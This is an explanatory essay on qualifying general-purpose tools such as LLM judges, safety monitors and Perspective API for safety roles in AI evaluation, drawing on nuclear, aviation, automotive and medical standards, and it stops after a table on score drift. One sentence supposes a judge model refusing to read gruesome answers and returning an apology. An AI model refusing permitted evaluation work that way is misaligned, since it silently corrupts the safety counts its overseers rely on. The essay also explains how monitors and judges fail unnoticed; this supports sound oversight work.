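# Qualifying General-Purpose Tools for Safety-Critical Roles in AI Evaluation and Monitoring

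## What it means to qualify an ordinary tool for a safety role

In engineering, qualifying a tool means gathering evidence that it is fit for a particular job before anyone relies on it for that job. Aviation and medicine have formal procedures for this. AI developers and the institutes that test their models have a similar need, because much of their safety work depends on tools made for other purposes, such as commercial content filters, general language models, software test suites, package servers and ordinary processors. A fault in one of these tools can defeat the safety measure that depends on it.

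Suppose a developer puts 1,000 dangerous requests to a new model before release. Nobody has time to read all the answers, so a second, general-purpose large language model (LLM) with a page of instructions labels each one "harmful" or "harmless". If the number of harmful answers stays under a limit, the developer releases the new model. Using a model to score answers is ordinary practice. For GPT-5, OpenAI used "LLM-based grading models" to score answers on a metric called not_unsafe, which records whether an answer followed company policy. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with that model, describes tests of the same kind as a way to ensure that the model's underlying behavior "meets our safety bar".

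The labelling model in the example is a non-specialised tool, meaning a product, model or machine that its makers did not design for the safety role it now has. A safety role is a specific task for which people rely on the tool, where a failure could let harm through or hide a danger. Here the role is to count harmful answers, and the release depends on that count. Qualification is documented evidence that a given version of the tool is fit for one stated safety role under stated conditions. The core of that evidence is a test against an acceptance criterion, which is a pass mark set before testing begins.

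The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies the same restriction when it qualifies measuring tools for drug and device research. FDA's *DDT Glossary* (DDT stands for drug development tool) defines qualification as a conclusion, reached through a formal regulatory process, that people can rely on a tool "within the stated context of use", meaning for a purpose and manner of use that are fully written down. In aviation, a qualified tool must give confidence "at least equivalent" to that of the process it replaces, according to the airborne software standard DO-178C, which the tool vendor LDRA quotes in *DO-330 Test tool qualification for aerospace applications*.

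The labelling model replaces a careful human reader, and human readers disagree with each other. *MUSE* (2026), which introduces a platform for safety-testing models on several media, reports how often its judge (a language model that scores answers by written instructions) agrees with people, using Cohen's kappa, a measure that discounts agreement by chance and reaches 1 when agreement is perfect. On one boundary between labels, the judge agreed with people at 0.61, while two people agreed with each other at 0.56. On the other boundary, the judge agreed with people at 0.57, and two people agreed at 0.69. The comparison between people covered only 50 answers, so the gaps are imprecise, but a judge can apparently be as good as a person on one boundary and worse on another.

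### Verification, validation, certification and benchmarking

Qualification gets confused with several related terms, and industries do not use any of them quite uniformly. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) maintains the international vocabulary of measurement, whose third edition is called VIM3. JCGM's *[VIM3] 2.44 verification* defines verification as "provision of objective evidence that a given item fulfils specified requirements". SEBoK's *Verification (glossary)*, part of a systems engineering reference work, gives the shorthand "the system was built right". A developer could verify that the labelling model always returns one of the two permitted words and answers within a second, even if the model labels half the dangerous answers wrongly.

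Validation closes that gap. JCGM's *[VIM3] 2.45 validation* defines it as verification in which the requirements are also "adequate for an intended use". Its example is a procedure ordinarily used to measure nitrogen in water, which a laboratory may also validate for human serum. The procedure stays the same but the sample changes, much as when a general language model is used to read bomb-making answers. Validation makes up most of a qualification. Qualification adds a fixed version of the tool, stated conditions, a pass mark and a record that others can rely on.

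Certification depends on who makes the statement. It is a "third-party attestation", according to the ISO/IEC 17000 standard quoted in *What is certification?* (2021), from the former International Accreditation Forum. A developer that tests its own judge and announces the result has made a first-party declaration. Neither form is in itself a legal guarantee, according to the notes in Gaia-X's *Attestation*, a glossary entry based on the same standard. A certificate may also be irrelevant to the role. For example, a supplier's certificate for information security management is no evidence of how many harmful answers its model would miss.

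Benchmarking ranks tools on a common set of tasks, but a ranking doesn't set a minimum standard. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, observes that benchmark suites mainly compare models on predefined tasks. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), for example, compared four candidate judges with human labels on 200 answers. GPT-4o-mini, the judge used throughout the study, agreed with the human labels most often, at 93%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 91%. This is a good reason to prefer GPT-4o-mini to the other three, but whether 93% is enough depends on what the judge is for and which answers make up the other 7%.

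### Tool, version and role

*Blind Refusal* (2026) studied whether models help people get around unjust or absurd rules. One judge answered several questions about the same responses, and two reviewers checked 200 of its assessments. The judge agreed almost perfectly with the reviewers on whether a response helped, deflected or flatly refused, with kappas of 0.891 and 0.933. Agreement was lower on whether a response was harmful, with kappas of 0.557 and 0.495, because the judge labeled responses harmful that the reviewers considered harmless. Every response the judge labeled harmless was also harmless by the reviewers' consensus.

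Whether the judge "works" depends on the task it is used for. In the same study, the same model classified refusals well but counted harmful responses poorly. It might still have made a decent first screen, since it missed no harmful responses in that sample.

The version matters as much, and it includes the written instructions. Commey ran small open models through sets of 30 test cases and varied only the wording of the prompt. The largest drop came when Qwen 2.5 7B had to answer from supplied documents and cite them. It passed 26 of 30 cases at first, but only 9 after Commey added general-purpose rules to the user's prompt. Qwen was the application under test, not a judge, and it is small by present standards, so the size of the drop does not carry over, but the lesson about wording does. *MUSE* identifies its judge as "gpt-5.2, prompt 2ed5255", which gives the model's name and a code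 for the exact instructions. Commey also notes that suppliers sometimes update a model without a clear new version number. OpenAI warns that its own policies, graders and datasets change over time, so readers should not generally compare scores across its system cards.

Specifying all this lets others reuse the evidence. Once the FDA has qualified a measuring tool under its medical device programme, device makers can use it without proving its suitability again, as long as they stay within the same context of use.

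### The two-by-two table

Return to the 1,000 answers, and suppose that experts later read them all. Their verdicts are the reference labels, the answers that count as correct when somebody tests a tool. The experts find 100 harmful answers and 900 harmless ones. Set against the tool's labels, they fall into four cells:

| | Truly harmful | Truly harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool's label: harmful | 80 (caught) | 18 (false alarms) | 98 |
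| Tool's label: harmless | 20 (missed) | 882 (rightly passed) | 902 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The miss rate is the share of truly harmful cases that the tool passes, here 20 of 100, or 20%. The false-alarm rate is the share of truly harmless cases that it flags, 18 of 900, or 2%. Precision is the share of flags that are right, 80 of 98, or about 82%. Prevalence is the share of truly harmful cases among all cases, 10% here. (Papers often write "false negative rate" and "false positive rate" for the first two. Those names depend on which label counts as positive, and with a metric like not_unsafe a false positive could be a missed danger.)

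Overall agreement with the experts is 96.2%, which sounds excellent until one notices that a program that stamped "harmless" on everything would score 90%. The count is stranger still. The tool reports 98 harmful answers and the truth is 100, although it has missed a fifth of the dangerous ones, because the 18 false alarms nearly fill the hole that the 20 misses left. With prevalence $p$, miss rate $m$ and false-alarm rate $f$, the share that the tool labels harmful is

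$$p(1-m) + (1-p)f,$$

which equals the true share only when $pm = (1-p)f$. The balance in the example is a coincidence of prevalence. Hold the tool's two error rates fixed and vary the number of harmful answers:

| Truly harmful per 1,000 | Caught | Missed | False alarms (rounded) | Tool's count | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 400 | 100 | 10 | 410 | 98% |
| 100 | 80 | 20 | 18 | 98 | 82% |
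| 10 | 8 | 2 | 20 | 28 | 29% |

The same tool understates harm in a bad model and nearly triples it in a good one.

In *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026), one author read 624 answers without seeing the judge's labels and found 258 safe and 366 harmful. The judge had wrongly flagged 6 of the safe answers (2.3%) and missed 3 of the harmful ones (0.8%). This is a strong result, though the reference labels come from one person. Because the paper gives the denominators, readers can apply these error rates to other data. If one answer in a hundred were harmful, the judge's precision would be about 30%.

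The judge in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* looks different once its errors are split. Of its 14 disagreements with the human labels, 13 were harmful answers that it passed. There were 112 harmful answers in the set, so the miss rate was 11.6%, against one false alarm among 88 safe answers (1.1%). The paper reports this openly and concludes that its harmful-response rates are mild underestimates for every method it compares. By the formula above, that holds only where the true harmful share is above roughly 9%. Below that, the rare false alarms outnumber the misses and the judge overstates harm. (The 9% is itself shaky, since it rests on a single false alarm.)

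How a tester picks the cases can also distort the rates. *MUSE* drew its validation sample by the judge's own labels and warns that raw agreement on such a sample does not represent the whole population. If the developer in the example had experts check all 98 flagged answers but only 98 of the 902 passed ones, the experts would find 80 caught cases and, on average, about two missed ones. The developer would then compute a miss rate under 3% for a tool whose true rate is 20%. Weighting each group back to its real size corrects this.

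### Four ways of failing

A tool in a safety role can miss a danger, as that judge did 13 times. A miss slightly lowers a percentage when the tool is used for counting, but a single miss may be a complete failure when the tool has to stop one catastrophic answer.

It can also raise too many alarms. In the last row of the table above, about 20 of every 28 flags are wrong, and somebody has to read them all. If that person runs out of time or starts dismissing flags unread, real problems can go unnoticed despite the tool's low miss rate. In a release test, a high false-alarm rate may also hide a real improvement between two models.

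A test can measure a tool's rates of misses and false alarms in advance. But if the supplier updates the model or an engineer loads the wrong settings, those rates may no longer apply, and the tool can give wrong results that look normal. For example, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card, a public safety document published on September 3, 2026, gave wrong values for the model on HealthBench, a set of health conversations, because of a misconfiguration in the evaluation runs. OpenAI corrected the values on September 22.

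Finally, a tool can stop working without anyone noticing. This is a particular danger for a monitor, a classifier or model that watches an AI system at work and raises alarms, because a broken monitor raises no alarms and neither does a working one when nothing is wrong. Judges can also fail unnoticed. In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, the judge returns one of two words, which software converts to 0 for safe or 1 for harmful. If a judge of this design refused to read the most gruesome answers and returned an apology instead, software that defaults to 0 when it finds neither word would count those answers as safe.

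### The same tool in two roles

How much any of these failures matters depends on what else stands between the tool's output and the decision. FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), a non-binding draft, defines model risk as a combination of model influence (how much weight the model's output carries relative to other evidence) and decision consequence (how bad a wrong decision would be), and adds that this is "not risk intrinsic to the model".

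Two invented cases show how risk depends on a model's influence over a decision and the consequence of a wrong one. In the first, an AI model alone decides which participants in a drug trial can go home after a dose that sometimes causes a life-threatening reaction. Both influence and consequence are high, so the risk is high. In the second, an AI system inspects the fill level of every vial of an injectable drug. A wrong fill could also hurt patients, so the consequence is high, but the manufacturer separately measures a sample from each batch. That lowers the model's influence, and FDA rates the risk as medium.

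If a reader intends to read all 1,000 transcripts and uses the labelling tool from the example only to put the suspicious ones on top, the 20 missed answers end up near the bottom of the pile and the reader gets to them a day later. If the tool decides alone, nobody sees those 20 answers.

A reader who reviews only the 98 flagged transcripts falls between the two. That person will correct the 18 false alarms, but no one checks the tool's decisions on the 20 misses. The check on the vials works because the sample comes from every batch, regardless of the AI system's result. The equivalent here is to also read a random sample of the 902 passed transcripts, though a sample of 100 would contain none of the 20 misses about one time in eleven.

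Aviation and car-making use much the same test to decide whether a tool needs qualifying, before they sort tools into formal classes. According to Rapita Systems, another tool vendor, a tool needs qualifying when it automates or replaces a manual process and nobody manually reviews its output. The FDA likewise asks for stricter performance criteria where model risk is high. In practice, a tool's role can change even if the tool doesn't. A team might adopt a judge to put transcripts in order for a reader, who gets busier and after some months reads only the transcripts it flags. The judge then has a safety role that no one has tested it for.

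## How nuclear, aviation, automotive and medical rules accept bought-in tools

American nuclear plants have put ordinary products into safety roles for decades. They used to buy safety equipment from suppliers with special nuclear quality programmes. As market conditions changed, many suppliers dropped those programmes and plants turned to commercial products, according to the *Guideline on Evaluation and Acceptance of Commercial Grade Digital Equipment* (1996) from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for power companies. The procedure for accepting such products, called commercial-grade dedication, dates from the late 1980s. It is probably the closest precedent for using a general language model in a safety test.

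### Nuclear dedication

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) document *Commercial-Grade Dedication* describes dedication as an acceptance process that gives "reasonable assurance" that a commercial item will perform its intended safety function. The item then counts as equivalent to one made under a nuclear quality programme. The assurance comes from verifying the item's critical characteristics, which are the design, material and performance properties that justify relying on it. For a circuit breaker, opening time could be one.

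NRC's *Inspection of Commercial-Grade Dedication Programs*, a procedure for the regulator's inspectors, describes how engineers choose the characteristics. They start from the item's safety function and service conditions, work out how it could credibly fail under those conditions, and pick the properties that matter to those failures. They set a verification method and an acceptance criterion for each one. Many design requirements are left out. For the judge that counts harmful answers among 1,000, the chosen properties might include its miss rate, its false-alarm rate, the share of answers for which it returns no usable verdict, and how often it repeats its verdict when given the same answer again. They would not include its price or its score on a mathematics exam.

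NRC recognises four ways to verify a characteristic. The last column of this table gives a possible equivalent for an AI judge.

| Method | What the buyer does | Restriction | Possible equivalent for a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Special tests and inspections | Tests the item after delivery | Checking part numbers and certificates is not enough | Run the judge on answers that experts have labelled |
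| 2. Survey of the supplier | Checks that the supplier's quality controls cover the chosen characteristics | Never the sole basis if those controls are undocumented or ineffective | Review how the supplier tests, numbers and releases its models |
| 3. Source verification | Watches manufacture or testing before the item ships | Needs a written plan | Watch the supplier test a model version before release |
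| 4. Performance record | Relies on documented past performance | Used together with another method | Study the record of the same judge version in the same kind of test |

Under the NRC's definition, tests after delivery are the primary method, and the other methods supplement them as necessary. A supplier's certificate can count only after the buyer has confirmed that adequate controls support it. By the same reasoning, when a model supplier announces an accuracy figure, somebody needs to check how the supplier obtained it and whether it concerns the right task. The NRC's *Dedication of Commercial-Grade Items for Use in Nuclear Power Plants* (2024) is the current regulatory guide to the methods its staff accept.

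In 1995 the NRC revised its rules to exclude items with a critical characteristic that nobody can verify after manufacture. Some people took this to rule out computer programs, but the NRC concluded that programs could still qualify because a buyer can audit the developer's checking work after the program is finished. EPRI's *Guideline for the Acceptance of Commercial-Grade Design and Analysis Computer Programs* (2013) describes this history and applies dedication to programs that engineers use to design and analyse a plant, such as those that calculate pipe stress. These programs are not installed in the plant's equipment, much as a judge in a release test is not part of the model it scores.

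Engineers can use such a program without dedication if they independently verify every result, by hand calculation or with a comparable proven program. If they rely on the program alone, they must dedicate it, which EPRI describes as verifying the results in advance.

EPRI compares this to a machine shop. If an inspector measures every finished part, the shop doesn't need to dedicate the drill. If nobody can measure the parts, the shop has to show that the drill always cuts correctly, and it may need to check the drill bits before and after each production run. An evaluation team could do something similar with little effort by having the judge grade a fixed set of labelled answers before and after every run, and investigating if the verdicts shift.

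### ISO 26262 and one judge classified twice

Carmakers classify software tools by what a malfunction could do and whether anyone would notice it. The scheme comes from ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, which covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics. *Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2016), a guide from the German electrical manufacturers' association ZVEI, explains the two ratings used in the scheme.

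Tool impact is TI1 if there is a sound argument that a malfunction can neither introduce an error into a safety-related product nor fail to detect one. Otherwise it is TI2. Tool error detection expresses how likely people or later checks are to prevent or catch the tool's wrong output: TD1 stands for high confidence, TD2 for medium and TD3 for low. Together the ratings give a tool confidence level, or TCL. Every TI1 tool gets TCL1. A TI2 tool gets TCL1, TCL2 or TCL3, following its detection rating. TCL1 requires no qualification. (The name is easy to misread. It refers to the confidence that the tool needs, so TCL3 is the most demanding.)

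For an AI judge, the impact rating is straightforward. Wildmoser, Philipps and Slotosch, in *Determining Potential Errors in Tool Chains*, ask whether a tool failure can put a safety-related fault into the product, and whether it can leave one undetected. Only two noes give TI1. A judge that passes harmful answers as harmless can leave a dangerous fault in the new model undetected, so it is TI2 however the team uses it. The detection rating is what changes:

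| Who checks the judge's 1,000 verdicts | Impact | Detection | Level | Qualification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person checks all of them | TI2 | TD1 | TCL1 | Not required |
| A person checks the flagged answers and a random sample of the rest | TI2 | TD2 at best | TCL2 | Required |
| A person checks only the flagged answers | TI2 | TD3 for misses | TCL3 | Required |
| Nobody checks any | TI2 | TD3 | TCL3 | Required |

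The judge has the same error rates in every row. In the earlier example, its software stayed the same, but it moved from TCL1 to TCL3 because the busy reader began reading only the flagged transcripts.

The TD1 rating in the top row is generous because it assumes that the person checking is right. The *MUSE* comparison showed that people disagree on close cases, so a second opinion is a weak check there. A checker who sees the judge's verdict first may also go along with it. The case for TD1 is stronger if people label the answers before they see the verdict.

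ISO 26262 has four methods for qualifying tools at TCL2 and TCL3. TASKING, a vendor of automotive software tools, lists them in this order: confidence from past use, evaluation of the tool's development process, validation of the tool, and development to a safety standard. How strongly ISO 26262 recommends each method depends on the tool's level and on the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which runs from A to D, with D the most demanding. It recommends the first two methods more strongly at ASIL A and B, and the last two more strongly at ASIL D.

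A team that rents a language model can rarely inspect how the supplier developed it, and past use is weak evidence if the model has changed since. The remaining option is validation, one of the two methods preferred where the stakes are highest.

### DO-330 and IEC 61508

In aviation, the software standard DO-178C has a companion for tools, DO-330. According to *Bit-Precise Conformance Testing of Simulink Model Checkers* (2026), DO-330 recommends qualification where the correctness of a tool's output is not clear from the output alone. How much evidence a tool needs depends on three criteria:

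- Criterion 1 covers a tool whose output becomes part of the airborne software, so that it could insert an error.
- Criterion 2 covers a tool that automates a check and could miss an error, where the team also uses its result to justify dropping or reducing other checks or development work.
- Criterion 3 covers a tool that could miss an error, where the team drops nothing else on its account.

The team combines the criterion with the level of the airborne software, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to D, where its effects would be minor. The result is one of five tool qualification levels (TQLs), with TQL-1 the strictest:

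| Software level | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| B | TQL-2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| C | TQL-3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| D | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

Suppose an AI judge were classified using this table at level A. If it were one check among several, it would fall under criterion 3 and need TQL-5. If the developer cancelled a round of expert testing because the judge's count looked good, the judge would fall under criterion 2 and need TQL-4. If the developer used the judge's verdicts as a reward signal to train the new model, its mistakes would shape the product itself, so it would most naturally fall under criterion 1 and need TQL-1. ISO 26262 rates the judge's impact as TI2 in all three cases, so the aviation scheme is more informative on this point.

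IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, similarly sorts the tools that engineers use during development into three classes. A T1 tool, such as a text editor, produces nothing that can contribute to the running code. A T2 tool supports testing or verification, and may fail to reveal a defect but cannot create one. A T3 tool, such as a compiler, produces output that contributes to the running code, and its user needs evidence that it conforms to its specification. A judge in a release test resembles a T2 tool, while a judge that supplies training rewards resembles a T3 tool.

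Both schemes set looser requirements for tools that check than for tools that build. This makes sense if building leaves few faults, because a faulty check does harm only if there is a fault for it to miss. AI developers can't count on that. A language model may well pick up dangerous knowledge from its training data, and they rely on later training and testing to deal with it. A checking tool that misses a fifth of the faults does much more harm when there are many of them. An AI judge therefore probably needs stricter qualification than the nearest aviation class requires.

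Qualifying a tool also requires a reference to compare it with. The study of Simulink model checkers tested programs that prove properties of engineering designs, and compared their results with those from Simulink, a widely used modelling tool. It assumed, without testing, that Simulink was correct. An AI team makes the same assumption when it accepts its experts' labels as the reference.

### Medical devices

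IEC 62304, the standard for medical device software, has a category called "software of unknown provenance", or SOUP. It covers generally available software not developed for medical devices, and older software without adequate development records. A manufacturer may build SOUP into a device but must identify it by title, maker and version. For devices in the higher risk classes, the manufacturer must also specify what the software has to do and what hardware and software it needs to run, and review the supplier's published list of known faults.

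SOUP becomes part of the product, so its AI counterpart is more a bought-in classifier that monitors a deployed system than a judge that scores answers in a laboratory. The fault list is hard to match for a language model, because a system card may describe general weaknesses but seldom lists specific faults that a customer can reproduce and work around.

In September 2025, the FDA finalised separate guidance on computer software assurance, which covers software that manufacturers use in production and quality control. A manufacturer identifies the software's intended use, decides whether a failure could foreseeably compromise safety, and chooses tests and records to match the risk. For low-risk uses, testers may explore the software without a script. High-risk uses call for more rigorous testing, which may mean scripts with expected results. An AI judge would belong in the high-risk group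 if its count alone decided a release.

### What changes with a hosted language model

These schemes were designed mainly for conventional software. Engineers could specify what a tool should do, the version they tested was the version they used, and the same input gave the same output. A hosted language model, which the supplier runs on its own computers and customers use over a network, may have none of these properties.

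Pipe-stress calculations have right answers and a known range of inputs. EPRI's 2013 guide accepts that there is reasonable assurance that normal use will not trigger hidden faults if a tool gives accurate results on test cases covering the planned calculations and that range. For a tool that detects harmful AI output, no formula defines "harmful" and nobody can list everything a future model might write, so tests rely on experts' labels and a sample of answers. The results are evidence about answers like those in the sample, but may not apply to a new model that writes in another language or hides instructions in a story.

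Version control is a bigger practical obstacle. EPRI's 1996 guideline advises plants to record the software revision of every device, order replacements by approved revision, have the supplier notify them of changes, and make sure a repair visit doesn't include an automatic update. A plant can also decline an update, but the customer of a hosted model can do so only if the supplier offers fixed versions, and only until it withdraws them. Downloading a model with open weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and running it locally largely removes this obstacle.

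Under nuclear rules, the NRC lets buyers test a sample from a batch if the items are of one type and were produced under essentially the same conditions at essentially the same time. If batches aren't controlled, a buyer may have to test every item. By analogy, each verdict from an AI judge is an item, and a fixed model version is the batch. If the supplier can change the model at any time without notice, a sample from Monday is poor evidence about Tuesday's verdicts. A strict reading of the rule would then require the team to check every verdict, so using the judge would save very little work.

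Unrepeatable output is the easiest of the three to handle. EPRI already lists precision, meaning repeatability, among the characteristics a buyer may need to verify. A team can run the same 1,000 answers through the judge several times and count the verdicts that change. But repeatability alone proves little, because a judge can miss the same 20 harmful answers every time.

Defenders of dedication reply that the procedure exists for products whose design the buyer did not control, and that it works by testing characteristics. EPRI says that when design information is missing, engineers can derive these characteristics by analysing how the program's function could fail. Wildmoser and colleagues describe a way to do this from a tool's outputs alone. They combine each output with guide words such as "too many", "too few" and "wrong", and ask what failure each combination would describe. For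 a judge model, "too many" could mean that it returned both labels, "too few" that it refused to read the answer and returned neither, and "wrong" that it called a harmful answer harmless. Engineers can therefore identify silent refusal, one of the more dangerous failures, without knowing how the model works internally.

An example in the 1996 guideline supports the reply. A plant replaces an analogue meter with a digital one that shows control-room operators a single value. The device is simple, easy to test and has been used widely and successfully, so the plant can accept it without surveying the supplier or reviewing the internal design in detail.

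The same guideline is much less encouraging about complex devices, and a language model is far more complex than a simple meter. Software fails because of design errors present from the start, not because of wear, and EPRI says that testing and inspection alone typically cannot verify this kind of reliability. It expects many digital devices to need tests, a supplier survey and a performance record together, and it traces most of the trouble with digital equipment to people treating devices as "black boxes". When the NRC decided to admit software, it also assumed that somebody could audit the developer's work.

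So the reply holds for some roles but not others. If a judge only counts harmful answers, its errors are common enough for a team to measure on a few hundred labelled cases and allow for. Knowing the judge's design would help, but the measured error rates are the main evidence. If a single missed answer could be catastrophic, the tolerable miss rate may be too low for any practical test to confirm. To justify relying on the tool, the team then needs internal evidence from the supplier or a second safeguard.

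Access to that evidence is uneven. A developer that uses its own model as a judge can examine the training records and release process, while an outside institute that rents a model usually cannot. Nuclear plants also had little bargaining power, because they made up a small part of most suppliers' markets. EPRI suggested paying suppliers for the time a survey takes and signing agreements to protect their confidential data. It also warned that dedication confirms a product's quality but does not improve it, so some products cannot pass at any cost.

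### New AI standards and the argument over safety cases

Standards bodies have begun to cover AI directly. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, covers AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI that helps engineers develop safety functions. The last of these is close to the use of AI as a tool, but the report gives guidance rather than requirements. ISO/PAS 8800, also from 2024, extends automotive safety practice to AI components in vehicles. Neither document is about using a rented language model to grade another model's answers.

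*Who Analyses the Analyser* (2026) uses a language model to look for hazards in engineered systems, and lists both documents among the relevant standards. The model's instructions forbid it to claim that an analysis satisfies regulatory requirements, and tell it to recommend review by an expert in the field. If the expert checks each result, this is the same arrangement under which the judge was classified as TCL1.

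There is a wider dispute over how closely AI developers should follow older industries. It centres on the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the idea in 1965, and several AI developers now include it in their safety policies. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that AI researchers have adopted the term but left out much of the practice. In the older industries, a safety case begins with the design and continues until the system is retired. They say AI safety cases mostly rely on tests of the finished model to justify its release. They contrast this with aircraft engines, which are safe to use because of engineering decisions made throughout development, with testing as one step among many.

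Joshua Clymer and colleagues, whose framework is a main target of this criticism, chose to concentrate on deployment decisions and noted that others could adapt the framework to training decisions. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, thinks that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case does collect evidence, all through development, and that his complaint fits the version AI researchers have adopted. They also concede that many quantitative methods, such as formal methods (mathematical proofs about software), may work poorly for frontier AI.

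Their argument is strongest for the model that a developer intends to release, since the developer controls how it is made and can keep evidence from the start. For bought-in tools, such as a judge, the older industries made an exception called dedication. Given what EPRI says about complex software, though, dedication gives little support to a team that wants to run one test and stop.

They are less convincing when they argue that there would be no reason to use safety cases if no techniques carried over from older industries, because a written argument that outsiders can challenge may be useful wherever the idea came from. They do expect some techniques to carry over. One candidate is the safety integrity level, which states how much risk reduction a safety function must deliver. They see a possible parallel in the capability levels at which AI developers promise stronger safeguards.

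The parallel is incomplete because IEC 61508 limits how often a function may fail, while the developers' levels generally set no comparable limit on how often the judge that measures the model may be wrong. Under IEC 61508, a function at integrity level 2 that acts only when needed may fail on at most one demand in 100. The developers' levels mostly describe what a model can do and which safeguards should follow.

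## Content classifiers as measuring instruments: Perspective API and open guard models

Perspective API (application programming interface) is a free online service that other programs can use to score text for toxicity. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched it in 2017 to help publishers and platforms moderate online comments. AI researchers later repurposed it to measure how often language models write abusive text.

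A user sends Perspective a short text and gets back a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Jigsaw, its developer, defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. By that definition, a courteous explanation of how to build a bomb isn't toxic. The score could at best help count abusive answers, which are only one kind of dangerous answer.

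Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, reviewed 241 papers that use or study Perspective API. Researchers used it to evaluate language models in 61 of them and to filter training data in 29. It was free, answered in about a tenth of a second and had Google's backing. Once it was part of well-known benchmarks, researchers had another reason to use it, because their results would be comparable with everyone else's.

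### RealToxicityPrompts

One of those benchmarks is *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020). It uses 100,000 sentences from web pages, 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective's scale, and cuts each in half. A language model receives the first half as a prompt and writes 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). Perspective scores each continuation, and a score above 0.5 counts as toxic. One of the two main measures is the share of prompts that lead to at least one toxic continuation. For GPT-3, this was 87% for toxic prompts and 50% for non-toxic ones.

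The second figure is hard to interpret without Perspective's false-alarm rate. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 2% of harmless continuations and its errors are independent. A model that never writes anything toxic would still get at least one flag in 25 continuations on about 40% of its prompts ($1 - 0.98^{25}$).

Gehman and colleagues checked Perspective on a small scale. Three of them judged 100 web documents and 100 texts written by GPT-2, an early language model. Perspective agreed with them on 88% of the web documents and 80% of the GPT-2 texts. The samples are too small to show that the gap is real, though lower agreement on GPT-2 texts would be unsurprising, since Perspective was trained on people's comments. Gehman and colleagues set no pass mark, and agreement rates don't separate misses from false alarms.

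Other developers used the same service. *GLaM* (2021), which introduced a large language model, used both the prompts and Perspective's scores. *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets* (2021) also used the scores, but noted that Perspective tended to flag identity terms and African American English, so it added human raters.

There was also confusion about what a score means. Gehman and colleagues treated it as the probability that a text is toxic. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw adjusted the scores on a set of texts that was half toxic and half harmless, so the reading holds only where half of all texts are toxic. If toxic and harmless texts otherwise resemble those in that set, a score $s$ at prevalence $p$ corresponds to odds of

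$$\frac{s}{1-s} \times \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

At a prevalence of 1%, a score of 0.7 then means a probability of about 2.3%.

### Comparing the scores with human ratings

*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021), a more thorough study from DeepMind, compared three ways of reducing a language model's toxicity: filtering its training text, filtering its output, and steering it away from toxic text as it wrote. The methods worked very well by Perspective's scores. The unmodified model produced at least one toxic continuation for 44% of non-toxic prompts, compared with 1% when the strictest training filter and the output filter were used together.

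They then collected human ratings of 300 continuations for each setting, with at least three raters per text. They oversampled high-scoring texts and weighted the ratings to correct for this. Human ratings of toxicity also fell, and on average they rose and fell with Perspective's scores. This gave some support for using Perspective to make rough comparisons between models.

The support was much weaker for the texts that still scored high. As the treatment became stronger, raters judged a smaller share of the continuations scoring above 0.75 to be toxic, and after the strongest treatments most of the flags were false alarms. This is the prevalence effect again, with precision falling as toxic texts become rarer. The word "gay" clearly caused some of the false alarms. For the model with the strictest training filter, 30.2% of the continuations scoring above 0.5 contained it.

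A developer who kept lowering the score could therefore end up teaching a model to avoid a subject. Welbl and colleagues found signs of this. Filtering hurt the model's ability to predict text about marginalised groups, and text in African American English, more than other text. They also prompted the strictly filtered model with tweets in two dialects. Perspective scored at least one continuation as toxic for 22% of the prompts in African American English and 14% of those in white-aligned English. Human raters read 100 samples for each dialect and found similar levels of toxicity.

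Welbl and colleagues pointed out that Perspective was intended for comments in forums and discussions, so model output falls outside its intended use. In the FDA's terms, researchers had moved the tool to a new context of use. Four years after Perspective's launch, this study supplied some of the missing evidence for that new use, for one model in English.

They also used a separate classifier for the output filter, so that Perspective wouldn't score outputs it had filtered, although it had already filtered the training text. Hartmann and colleagues describe how often researchers went without that separation and used the same service to label training examples, remove text from training data and evaluate the finished models. Engineers call this weakness a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several safeguards that people assume are independent. If Perspective misses an insult,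 the insult stays in the training data, and Perspective misses it again when the model repeats it.

### One threshold, two versions

Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time. It had an announcement group for updates, but told users that it couldn't announce them all and that scores might change without notice. Users could not call an earlier version. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) measured how these changes affected published results.

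In February 2023, they sent the *RealToxicityPrompts* prompts through the service again. The published scores dated from before September 2020. The prompts were the same and so was the threshold of 0.5:

| | Published scores | New scores |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts above 0.5 | 21,744 | 11,676 |
| Other prompts | 77,272 | 87,475 |
| Share above 0.5 | 22.0% | 11.8% |

The number of toxic prompts fell by 46%, with about 10,000 prompts dropping below the threshold and 232 rising above it. Pozzobon and colleagues give the drop as 49% in their text, which doesn't match their table.

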